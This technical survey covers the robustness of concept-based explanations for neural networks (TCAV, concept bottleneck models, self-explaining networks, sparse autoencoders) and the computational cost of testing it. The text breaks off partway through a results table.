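# Robustness of concept-based explanations and the computational cost of measuring it

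## Concept-based explanations and what it means to test their robustness

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms that people use, such as "striped" or "curved beak". Much of the work concerns neural networks that classify images, though researchers now apply the same ideas to language models. An explanation is robust if it stays much the same under changes that should not matter, such as a little noise in the picture, a different set of photographs to define "striped", or a new random seed. Testing this means recomputing the explanation under many such changes, which can take an impractical amount of computing time on a large model.

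Suppose a network scores a photograph for each class on a list and gives "zebra" the highest score. One common explanation is a heat map, which assigns every pixel a weight, often the derivative of the zebra score with respect to that pixel. If the map is brightest over the animal's flank, we still don't know whether the stripes, the outline or the colour of the flank raised the score. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues criticise heat maps for this limitation in their survey of the field, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A concept-based explanation would instead be a short list of weighted concepts, such as "striped" 0.6, "four-legged" 0.3 and "grass" 0.1 (these numbers are invented). Producing such a list requires finding out how the network encodes each concept, and then how much each concept affects the output.

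### Four ways to bring in concepts

One way to represent a concept is as a direction in a network's activation space, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) do in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To represent stripes, for example, a user collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then runs both sets through the network up to an intermediate layer. Each picture's activations are the list of numbers it produces at that layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's dividing plane, pointing towards the striped side.

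To test whether stripes matter for zebras, Kim and colleagues compute how the zebra score changes when the activations of a zebra photograph move slightly along the CAV. This sensitivity is $\nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$, where $f(x)$ is the activations, $h$ is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and $v$ is the CAV. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which the sensitivity is positive. If 80 of 100 photographs give positive values, the score is 0.8, however small those values are. Any set of photographs, even unrelated ones, yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues refit the vector against fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

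A designer can also build the concepts into the model. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues studied in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one function $g$ turns the image into a list of concept values and another, $f$, computes the label from that list alone, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. Their model for knee x-rays predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and computes a severity grade from them. A radiologist who disagrees with the bone spur value can change it and get a new grade. Training requires concept labels for every image (*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026). The self-explaining networks in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) can learn their own concepts. They pair each concept value with a weight that varies from input to input, and the list of pairs is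 the explanation.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no concept labels and leave the original model as it is. An SAE is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer vector in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from it. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this form:

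$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to keep the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, while a penalty discourages $z$ from having large entries or many nonzero ones. The entries of $z$ are called latents, and one SAE in the study has 24,576 of them. A latent might respond to blue plumage, but a person has to name it by looking at the images that activate it most.

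The last approach replaces weights with logical statements about sets of concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that suffices for the label, so that as long as these concepts stay, the network still outputs "zebra" whichever of the others one erases from the activations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label. In both cases, "minimal" means that no concept can be removed from the set without breaking its defining property. The statement "striped and four-legged suffice" is therefore either true or false of the model, and checking it by brute force means trying every combination of the remaining concepts.

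These methods use different terms, but they all fit one general description of a concept. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a concept as a function that takes a model's activations and returns one number. For a CAV, the function projects the activations onto the vector; for a CBM, it picks out a single unit; and for an SAE, it projects the activations and sets negative values to zero. The same kind of test can therefore be adapted to all of them.

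### What changes, and what the tester watches

A robustness test must specify what changes. It may be the input, as when faint noise is added to the zebra photograph or one word is replaced in a sentence. It may be the examples, with the photograph kept fixed, as when two users collect different pictures of stripes or one user draws a new batch of random pictures. It may also be only the random seed of a training run. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that separate training runs of an SAE are likely to produce different dictionaries of concepts, so even the list of available concepts depends on the seed.

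The tester must also decide whether to measure changes in the concept values (how striped the picture is), their importance scores (how much stripes count towards "zebra"), or the final label. One can change without another. Noise might halve the value of "striped" without changing the label, or change the importance scores without changing any concept value. Concept values can also be what the tester disturbs. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), for example, flips concepts at random and measures the effect on the label.

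Tests of explanations usually require the predicted label to stay the same while the explanation changes, because an explanation that changes along with the decision may simply be correct. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a harder case, in which the classifier really does use background noise and uses it differently from one picture to the next. They say that whether the explanation should stay steady depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging the model wants to see every influence on the output, including artefacts, whereas someone who hopes to learn about zebras wants only the influences that persist across neighbouring pictures. For the engineer, an explanation that changes between similar pictures may be accurately showing a flaw in the model.

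### Robustness and faithfulness

Faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input, is separate from robustness. A program that prints "striped 0.6, four-legged 0.3, grass 0.1" for every photograph is perfectly robust but useless. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) make the same point formally in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, showing that the explanation that minimises sensitivity to small input changes is a constant. They therefore measure faithfulness with a different quantity. They disturb the input substantially, use the explanation to predict how much the output will change, and average the squared error of the prediction, which would be large for the program above.

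However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robustness and faithfulness go together, because without robustness several conflicting explanations of the same behaviour can coexist, so requiring it should help to find the faithful one. Some evidence supports this. Yeh and colleagues usually improved both measures by averaging an explanation over a small neighbourhood of the input, although averaging over a wide enough neighbourhood pushes the explanation back towards a constant. Robustness can rule out bad explanations, but it can't identify the right one among those that remain.

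Faithfulness is itself hard to measure. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the usual criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This is one reason to report robustness and faithfulness separately. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures both but combines them in a weighted sum, called a "trust score". With equal weights, an explanation that never changes would get at least half the maximum score, even if it were unfaithful.

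### The worst-case test

Most of the tests are versions of one formula. Write $E(x)$ for the explanation of input $x$, $B(x)$ for the set of altered inputs that the tester allows, and $D$ for a distance between two explanations. The worst case is

$$W(x) = \max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(E(x), E(x')\big)$$

When the change concerns the example photographs or the seed, the maximum is taken over those and $x$ stays fixed. For images, $B(x)$ is often a ball containing every image within some Euclidean distance of $x$ (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) illustrates the scale with a radius of 1.0, which allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, the full range, or of 8 levels in each of a thousand pixels.

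The formula requires three things, and each can go wrong. First, the tester must already have identified the concepts. If two SAEs come from different training runs, latent 512 in one has no particular relation to latent 512 in the other, so the tester must match the latents before comparing them. Second, the tester needs a way to measure how the model uses the concepts, such as a derivative, a built-in weight, or the effect of an erasure. Third, the distance must capture the differences that matter to a reader of the explanation. One option is to add up the absolute changes in the weights. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) instead counts how many of the most active latents drop out of the top group, so changes in activation size within the group do not affect the result. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide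 the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The largest ratio that a search finds near $x$ is the local Lipschitz estimate. It has no ideal value, and they use it only to compare methods.

The allowed set also depends on an assumption. Ideally, a test of concept-based explanations would make small changes in meaning, but nobody can search the space of meanings directly. Li and colleagues instead edit the words of a prompt and assume that a few edits change its meaning only slightly. This is often true, but adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning.

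### Looking for the maximum

Gradient ascent is the quickest method where it works. It calculates, for every pixel at once, whether raising or lowering the brightness slightly would increase the distance between the two explanations. It then adjusts all the pixels accordingly, moves the image back into the allowed set if it has left it, and repeats. This requires an explanation method that is differentiable from end to end, and many are not. Gradient ascent is also harder to apply to text, because a word can't be changed slightly. One remedy is to use gradients to list promising replacement words, then compute the actual distance between the explanations for each.

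Black-box search, which doesn't use gradients, tries an altered input, records the distance, and uses the results so far to choose the next input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a form of black-box search that keeps a running statistical estimate of where large distances are likely. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, two slow explanation methods. On photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, even that took too much computation to repeat across a dataset, so they tested a few images.

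Sampling is simpler still: draw random changes, compute the explanation for each, and make no attempt to steer.

### What each result proves

A search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If it finds an altered photograph at distance 0.8, the worst case is at least 0.8. If the largest distance it finds is 0.1, the worst case is at least 0.1, but a better search might find 1.5. A search can therefore show that an explanation is fragile, but not that it is robust. Random sampling estimates the average change, and taking four times as many samples halves the error. However, the average may be tiny even if a rare alteration changes the explanation completely. The largest distance among the samples is also only a lower bound on the worst case, and usually a weak one.

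A certificate gives an upper bound on how much an explanation can change under any allowed change to the input. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, replace each input value with a range and push the ranges through the network, forwards and then backwards. This produces a range for each entry of the explanation, and no allowed change to the input can move the entry outside its range. The calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary passes through the network. The ranges are wider than necessary, so a failure to certify an explanation does not show that it is fragile. The method also covers only explanations based on the gradient with respect to the input, which excludes most concept-based ones.

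Randomized smoothing uses sampling to give certificates for a wider class of methods. It runs the method on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input within a certain radius can overturn the result. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies this to heat maps, with a vote on whether each pixel belongs among the most important. Because the votes come from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. It also covers only the smoothed explanation produced by the vote, which may differ from the original.

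The bounds reverse when a study reports the share of cases that survive instead of the size of the damage. A certified share is a lower bound on the true share, and an attack gives an upper bound, as *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) notes. For one network in that study, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

### Counting the cost

The bill for a test is roughly a product of five numbers:

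$$\text{inputs tested} \times \text{search steps} \times \text{candidates per step} \times \text{cost of one explanation} \times \text{repeats}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the explanation of the original zebra photograph gives "striped", "four-legged" and "grass" weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that distance is the sum of the absolute changes in these weights. A thousand random noisy copies give an average distance of 0.1. A search of 50 steps with 20 candidates each finds a copy, still labeled "zebra", with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so its distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. The average alone would have made the explanation look stable. A certificate shows that the distance cannot exceed 1.2, so the true worst case lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

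The sampling and the search each needed 1,000 explanations for this photograph. At a tenth of a second per explanation, with 100 photographs and five repeats under different seeds, each test takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. A certificate that takes as long to compute as four explanations, where one exists, needs 200 seconds for the same 500 cases.

The time needed to compute one explanation is the factor that varies most. If the tester changes the striped photographs instead of the zebra, every candidate needs a new CAV, and at ten seconds per refit the search takes 58 days instead of 14 hours. In exact logical search, 20 concepts give 1,048,576 combinations to keep or erase, and going through them at a hundredth of a second each takes nearly three hours for a single photograph. Canizales and colleagues cut each check to one pass through the network by assuming that restoring an erased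 concept never changes the model's prediction from its original label. If each of the five repeats needs a new SAE that takes ten hours to train, training adds 50 hours, more than three times as long as the 14-hour search.

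## Self-explaining neural networks and the first stability measure based on concepts

In 2018, most research on explaining neural networks tried to work out why a finished model had produced a particular output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead started with linear regression, which is already easy to interpret, and made it more flexible step by step. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights show how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. But a model this simple is often inaccurate, especially on images.

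Their first change was to let the weights depend on the input, with a neural network computing a new list of weights, $\theta(x)$, for every $x$. They then replaced raw features such as pixels with a short list of concept values, $h(x)$, which another network computes. The result is the self-explaining neural network (SENN):

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Each class has its own weights. If "diagonal stroke" has the value 0.9 in a picture of a handwritten 7, and its weight for the class "7" is 2, it adds 1.8 to the score for that class (these numbers are invented).

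When the concepts are unlabelled, the network has to learn them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train $h$ together with a decoder that rebuilds the image from the concept values alone, and add a penalty that keeps most of the values near zero. A person then interprets each concept by looking at the training images that activate it most. In a model trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, one influential concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

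Without some restriction on $\theta$, though, the model is no easier to interpret than any other deep network. Suppose two nearly identical images of a 7 both have the concept values (1, 1). The weights (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both give a score of 2, so the network could use the first pair for one image and the second pair for the other. The prediction would be the same, but the explanations would contradict each other.

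### Measuring change against the concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore required $\theta$ to be "locally difference bounded" by $h$. This means that for every input $x_0$ there are numbers $\delta > 0$ and $L$ such that

$$\|x - x_0\| < \delta \quad \text{implies} \quad \|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$$

In words, close to $x_0$ the weights may change by at most $L$ times as much as the concepts do. An ordinary local Lipschitz condition uses the change in the input, $\|x - x_0\|$, as the bound's reference. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the change in the concepts instead because they want the model to behave like a linear function of its concepts. If a small change to the picture doesn't change any concept value, the weights can't change either, which rules out the two contradictory 7s if they are close enough together.

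Both $\delta$ and $L$ can differ from one input to the next. One of the paper's referees at NIPS 2018 objected that this makes the model interpretable only in a very small region around each input, whereas a user wants to compare an input with the whole data set. The referee added that $\theta$ is an opaque network, so the design moves the opacity elsewhere. The first objection is fair as a criticism of the definition, which covers only neighbouring inputs and does not limit how much the weights can change between a 7 and a distant 2.

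The definition also says only that some $L$ exists. To compare models, a tester needs to know how large it has to be, and can adapt the local Lipschitz estimate by dividing by the change in the concepts:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|_2}{\|\Delta h\|_2}$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ and $\Delta h$ are the changes in the weights and in the concept values when $x'$ replaces $x$, and $x'$ can be any input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola print "argmax" instead of "max" in both of their 2018 papers. Argmax would return the $x'$ at which the ratio is largest, but they report the ratios themselves. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) print the formula with "max" in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*.

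The stability ratio depends heavily on whether the change in the weights is divided by the change in the input or by the change in the concepts. Suppose a search moves an image by 0.01, and in response the concept values move by 0.001 and the weights by 0.05. The ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5 relative to the input and 0.05/0.001 = 50 relative to the concepts. If the network had learned more sensitive concepts, which moved by 0.02 for the same change to the image, the concept ratio would be only 2.5, even though the weights changed by the same amount. Concepts that change a lot when the image barely changes therefore improve the concept-based score.

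The score also depends on the units of the concepts. Multiplying every concept value by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged. But in the example, the weights would then move by 0.005 and the concepts by 0.01, so the ratio would fall from 50 to 0.5. Two self-explaining networks can therefore make identical predictions and have stability scores that differ by a factor of 100.

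*CoxSE* (2024) adapts self-explaining networks to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. It measures the angle between two explanations instead of the distance, because two models that differ only by a scaling factor would otherwise get different stability values. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output, and compares the results for seven explanation methods. Dividing by the change in the input gave the lowest median instability for every method. A stability figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports the denominator.

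### Why the search costs more for LIME and SHAP

Every part of a self-explaining network is differentiable, including the computation of the explanation, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradients to search for the largest ratio. The explanation requires no extra computation, since the network already computes $\theta(x)$ and $h(x)$ to make its prediction.

LIME and SHAP explain a trained model's prediction by feeding the model many altered copies of the input and fitting a weighted sum to the outputs. The weights are the explanation. This procedure is not differentiable end to end, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured its stability with Bayesian optimisation instead of gradients. They divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input, because these methods have no concepts.

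The companion workshop paper limits both LIME and SHAP to 40 calls per input. The main paper keeps this limit for LIME but allows SHAP 200 calls, the same as every other method except SENN. Each call produces one complete explanation, and the main paper used 100 samples per explanation for LIME and SHAP. The search for LIME therefore needs about 40 × 100 = 4,000 model queries per input. The search for SHAP needs about 20,000 under the main paper's limit and 4,000 under the companion paper's. The companion paper tested 100 MNIST digits, so at 4,000 queries each, testing one method on this small data set takes about 400,000 queries.

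Even so, these searches are small. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so 200 calls are not enough to change each pixel once. The resulting lower bound is likely to be loosest for LIME, which had the fewest calls. This favours LIME in a comparison, because a better search could only raise its estimate. The gradient search on SENN may also have stopped short of the maximum, and the estimates don't show how far short.

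Random sampling adds a different kind of error. Unless the tester fixes the random seed, LIME can return two slightly different explanations for the same input. If they differ by 0.02 and the search compares inputs that are 0.001 apart, sampling noise alone can produce a ratio of 20. More samples per explanation would reduce the noise, but every call would require more computation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested only a few colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels because each contains 150,528 numbers. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, their search found an altered copy that a person could hardly distinguish from the original. The heat map for the copy was very different, even though the classifier's probability for the breed only moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307. This example proves that explanations of large image classifiers can be fragile, but a few examples are not enough to estimate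 how often this happens.

They also proposed a version that needs less computation, which compares $x$ only with other inputs in the data set that lie within distance $\epsilon$ of it. The tester computes one explanation per data point and then only has to compare pairs. They used this version on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, where the test set has about 600 people. At 100 model queries per explanation, that would take about 60,000 queries. A separate search for each person, with 40 calls to the explanation method per search, would take about 2.4 million.

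The version that needs less computation also suits COMPAS because most of its variables are categories, and changing a category by 0.01 makes no sense. But it compares only inputs in the data set, so it misses any other inputs where the explanation is unstable. An input with no neighbours within $\epsilon$ gets no estimate. This would usually happen with photographs, since two separate photographs are almost never that close in every pixel. A low value may therefore reflect only sparse data.

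### Training the network to be stable

Running a search for every training image would be far too slow, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train for stability with a substitute. If the weights were constants, the chain rule would give the gradient of the output as $\theta^\top J_h$, where the Jacobian $J_h$ is the table of derivatives of every concept with respect to every input number. They penalise the difference between the true gradient and this ideal:

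$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\big\|$$

Training then minimises the classification error plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_\theta$, along with the terms that shape the concepts. A larger $\lambda$ gives stability more weight. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so the penalty adds some computation to each training step but requires no search.

The product rule shows what the penalty really measures. The gradient of $\sum_i \theta_i h_i$ has one part that comes from changes in the concepts, $\sum_i \theta_i \nabla h_i$, and another that comes from changes in the weights, $\sum_i h_i \nabla\theta_i$. Subtracting $\theta^\top J_h$ removes the first part, so the penalty is the size of the second:

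$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \Big\|\sum_i h_i(x)\,\nabla\theta_i(x)\Big\|$$

The penalty is related to the Lipschitz estimate but differs from it. In the example of the two 7s with concept values (1, 1), suppose the weights drift smoothly from (3, −1) to (−1, 3) as one picture turns into the other. The first weight falls by as much as the second rises, so the sum above is zero along the path and the penalty does not detect the drift. The Lipschitz ratio would be infinite, because the weights moved and the concepts did not. The penalty is also unaffected by changes in the weight of a concept whose value is zero.

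In experiments on COMPAS and a breast cancer data set, raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ made explanations more stable, as measured by lower Lipschitz estimates. Two people in COMPAS who differed only in whether their record listed them as African American received more consistent explanations from a network trained with the penalty than from one trained without it.

On MNIST, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting, $\lambda = 1$. That is a rise from 89 errors to about 130 on the 10,000 test digits. A moderate penalty sometimes improved accuracy on the tabular data, probably because it discouraged overfitting. MNIST is an easy task, however, so its results are weak evidence about harder ones. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the self-explaining network reached 78.56% accuracy, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola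 considered normal for a model of its size.

Four graduate students, Hussain, Hoenes, Bardarov and the writer of the blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, rebuilt the system from scratch. They matched the original accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but as they strengthened the penalty, accuracy fell significantly faster than in the original paper. They also had trouble finding digits whose explanations made sense. The post cautions that many factors could account for the differences and that they do not invalidate the original results. Still, the claim that stability barely reduces accuracy rests on one set of experiments that an independent team could not fully reproduce.

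### The comparison with other methods

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared the Lipschitz estimates of SENN with those of other explanation methods and reported that SENN was substantially more stable on every data set. They compared it with LIME and SHAP on five small tabular data sets, on subjects such as diabetes and heart disease. On MNIST, they compared it with six methods, including LIME and several that draw heat maps from gradients.

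According to the paper's appendix, the networks for the tabular data sets use $h(x) = x$, so their "concepts" are the raw input columns, not learned concepts. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, since the stability measure divides by the same change in the input for every method. But the results support a narrower claim, that a network trained to have slowly changing weights has more stable explanations, in terms of raw features, than LIME or SHAP.

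Even this difference may come partly from the models rather than the explanation methods. In the companion paper, LIME and SHAP explained random forests on tabular data, and a random forest's output jumps whenever an input crosses one of many thresholds. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) argues more generally that a high Lipschitz value may just reflect a real change in the classifier's behaviour near the input.

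*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) proves this point as a theorem. It replaces the worst case with astuteness, the probability that two inputs at most $r$ apart get explanations whose distance is at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the training penalty). If the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input, exact SHAP explanations of $d$ features satisfy this condition with probability 1 for $\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$, using Euclidean distance. With 100 features and $L = 1$, the explanation can change by at most 20 times as much as the input.

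Computing the bound requires no search over explanations, but it does require knowing how smooth the model is, which is hard to calculate for a neural network. The bound also applies only to exact SHAP values, not the sampled approximations people use. Khan and colleagues found in experiments that training a model to be smoother also made its SHAP explanations more consistent. A fair test of SENN would therefore compare it with LIME or SHAP applied to an equally smooth model.

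The MNIST part of the comparison does use learned concepts, but its ratios are in different units. For one handwritten 7, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give a ratio of 0.01 for SENN, 0.91 for the most stable rival and 6.23 for LIME. SENN's ratio is the change in concept weights divided by the change in concepts, while the others are changes in pixel weights divided by changes in pixels. Dividing SENN's concept values by 10 and multiplying its weights by 10 would not change its predictions, but it would raise its ratio from 0.01 to 1, just above the best rival's. The training penalty would not prevent this, because the two factors cancel in each product $h_i \nabla\theta_i$. So the MNIST figures cannot establish that SENN's explanations are more stable than heat maps.

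Some recent applications avoid learned concepts as well. In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) trained a SENN to decide which base stations a phone should connect to, in a simulation with three phones and three stations. Engineers already understand its 13 inputs, such as signal strength, so the network uses them directly as concepts, with $h(x) = x$. With a weak penalty, it scored 1.805 on average, against 1.803 for an ordinary neural network and 1.428 for the best hand-written rule.

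Their stability figures are harder to interpret. Their printed formula has the change in the model's output in the numerator instead of the change in $\theta$. By that formula, a linear model with large fixed weights would count as unstable, although its explanation never changes. They also describe a trade-off between stability and performance, in which less stable models should perform better, but they report that performance falls both as the penalty rises and as the Lipschitz constant rises.

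### Changing the concepts and leaving the weights alone

A SENN explains a prediction with a list of pairs, each containing a concept value and a weight, but the Lipschitz estimate treats only the weights as the explanation. Zheng and colleagues therefore targeted the concept values. For a SENN with 12 concepts, trained on MNIST, they searched for a small change to a picture of a 9 that would make its concept values resemble those of a 2. A second term in the search objective kept the predicted label at 9. They used repeated gradient steps and let each pixel change by at most 0.3.

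The attack brought the picture's concept values close to those of the 2, although the altered picture still looked like a 9 and the network still labelled it 9. The weights barely changed, whereas Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as if the network were looking at a 2. Across the test set, an altered digit was usually closer in concept values to some digit of another class than an unaltered digit was to its nearest neighbour in its own class.

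An attack like this produces an excellent stability score. If the concept values move by 2 and the weights by 0.01, the ratio is only 0.005, so the search for the largest ratio would pass over the altered image, even though a person reading the explanation would see a completely different set of concepts.

Zheng and colleagues gave a stronger example with PrototypeDL, an earlier network that compares each image with a set of learned prototypes, here 15 typical digits. Its concept values are the distances to the prototypes, and its weights are the same for every input. The numerator of the estimate is therefore always zero, which gives the network a perfect score by construction. Before the attack, the closest prototype to one picture of a 2 was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterwards, the closest was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the nearest 2 was 1.12 away. The network still classified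 the picture as a 2, so anyone relying on the explanation would conclude that it did so because the picture looked like a 0.

To fix this, Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a second stability condition that limits how much $h$ can change when the input changes. In the earlier example, the weights moved 50 times as far as the concepts, and the concepts moved 0.1 times as far as the image, so the weights moved 50 × 0.1 = 5 times as far as the image. Bounding both factors limits the change in the whole explanation, including the concept values, which the first condition alone leaves unbounded. Later attacks on concept bottleneck models also target the concept values.

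Günther, Höhn and Schnuck put this suggestion into practice in *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They first attacked a standard SENN of their own, with a slightly smaller limit of 0.2 per pixel, and again found that small changes could often give a digit the concepts of another class. They then built a version with a penalty on the gradient of the concepts with respect to the image. The attack rarely succeeded on this version, and its accuracy on MNIST was 99.03%, compared with 98.89% for the standard one. However, they also changed how the network learns its concepts, training it to place digits of the same class close together and digits of different classes far apart. That alone could make it harder to move a 9 towards a 2, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the stability penalty.

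## How much concept vectors vary with the random examples

A trained self-explaining network returns the same weights each time it processes the same image, but TCAV scores are less repeatable because the user fits each concept activation vector (CAV) using randomly chosen pictures. Two people can test the same network with the same photographs of stripes and get different scores. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.7 in one run, which suggests that stripes usually raise the class score, and 0.5 in another, which suggests no consistent effect.

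### The procedure, and where chance enters

The CAV comes from a linear classifier that separates striped pictures from random ones at one layer. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity to stripes. In one test, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept. An image layer usually produces a grid of numbers for each channel, and the user flattens these grids into one list per picture before fitting the classifier.

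Each sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV and the gradient of the zebra score. The gradients don't depend on the CAV, so the user can compute them once and reuse them. Each repeat then needs only the activations of the new random pictures, a new classifier and one dot product per zebra photograph.

The CAV varies between repeats because each repeat uses different random pictures. The fitting can also add variation if the software trains the classifier by stochastic gradient descent, which visits the examples in random order. The concept pictures and the layer affect the CAV too, but the user chooses these and keeps them the same in every repeat.

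Kim and colleagues use a t-test to check whether the average score over repeated runs differs from 0.5. The test divides the difference by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. They halve the usual significance threshold to correct for multiple tests. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras, and the test correctly eliminated it.

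Significance depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose 500 runs, the typical number in the original paper, give an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.0045 and the t-value is about 4.5, so the concept passes easily even though its score is barely above the neutral 0.5. Now suppose two runs give 0.90 and 0.94. The t-value is 21, but with only two runs the p-value is 0.03, which is above the halved threshold of 0.025, so the concept fails. The usage example for the TCAV software on PyPI, the Python package index, sets the number of random experiments to two. The *TCAV Image* tutorial for Captum, a widely used explanation library, draws four random sets of 120 pictures. Both are demonstrations, but copying their settings gives a very weak test.

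### How quickly the vector settles

To work out how many random examples are enough, Wenkmann and Garreau keep $n$ concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, $N$, grow. This matches practice, since a concept in Broden, a standard collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples on average, whereas random pictures are almost free. They study a CAV from logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. If $\beta_N$ is the CAV fitted with $N$ random examples, their main theorem is

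$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

When the number of random examples $N$ is large, the CAV is approximately normally distributed around a fixed vector $\beta_\infty$. Under one further technical condition, its total variance, the sum of the variances of its entries, is roughly a constant divided by $N$. Using ten times as many random examples therefore cuts the variance to about a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

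The theorem rests on four assumptions. Some random activations must lie beyond the average concept activation in every direction. The classifier's constant term must fall at a matching rate as random examples increasingly outnumber concept examples. The CAV must converge to a fixed vector. Extreme activations must be rare, which is true whenever activations are bounded or normally distributed.

The third assumption already states that the CAV converges, so the theorem adds the rate of convergence. The limit $\beta_\infty$ also depends on the particular set of concept examples. If every striped photograph in that set happens to show fabric, using a million random pictures will give a very precise direction for striped fabric rather than for stripes in general.

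The $1/N$ is easier to see with the difference-of-means method, a simpler way to compute a CAV that subtracts the average random activation from the average concept activation, $\beta_N = \bar{x} - \bar{z}$. With the concept examples fixed, only $\bar{z}$ varies. It is the average of $N$ independent random activations, so its variance is the variance of one activation divided by $N$. This is exact for every $N$ and requires only that the random activations have a finite variance.

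Wenkmann and Garreau tested the prediction on four kinds of data. For each $N$ from 10 to 300, they fitted 50 CAVs with separately drawn random examples, measured their scatter, and repeated this ten times. The image networks included ResNet-50, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". For tables, they used a small network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts. For text, they used the language models BERT and SmolLM2 on film reviews, with groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts. For multimodal data, they applied the visual concepts to CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which process pictures and text together.

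They conclude that the variance falls roughly as $1/N$ in all four settings. The curves they fitted, of the form $a/N + b$, give this mixed support, because $b$ is a part of the variance that extra random examples don't remove. The table gives the variance on these curves at $N = 10$ and $N = 300$. Under a pure $1/N$ law, the variance would fall by a factor of 30 between the two.

| Network and layer | Logistic regression | Hinge loss | Difference of means |
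|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | 0.87 → 0.13 | 0.79 → 0.50 | 0.73 → 0.03 |
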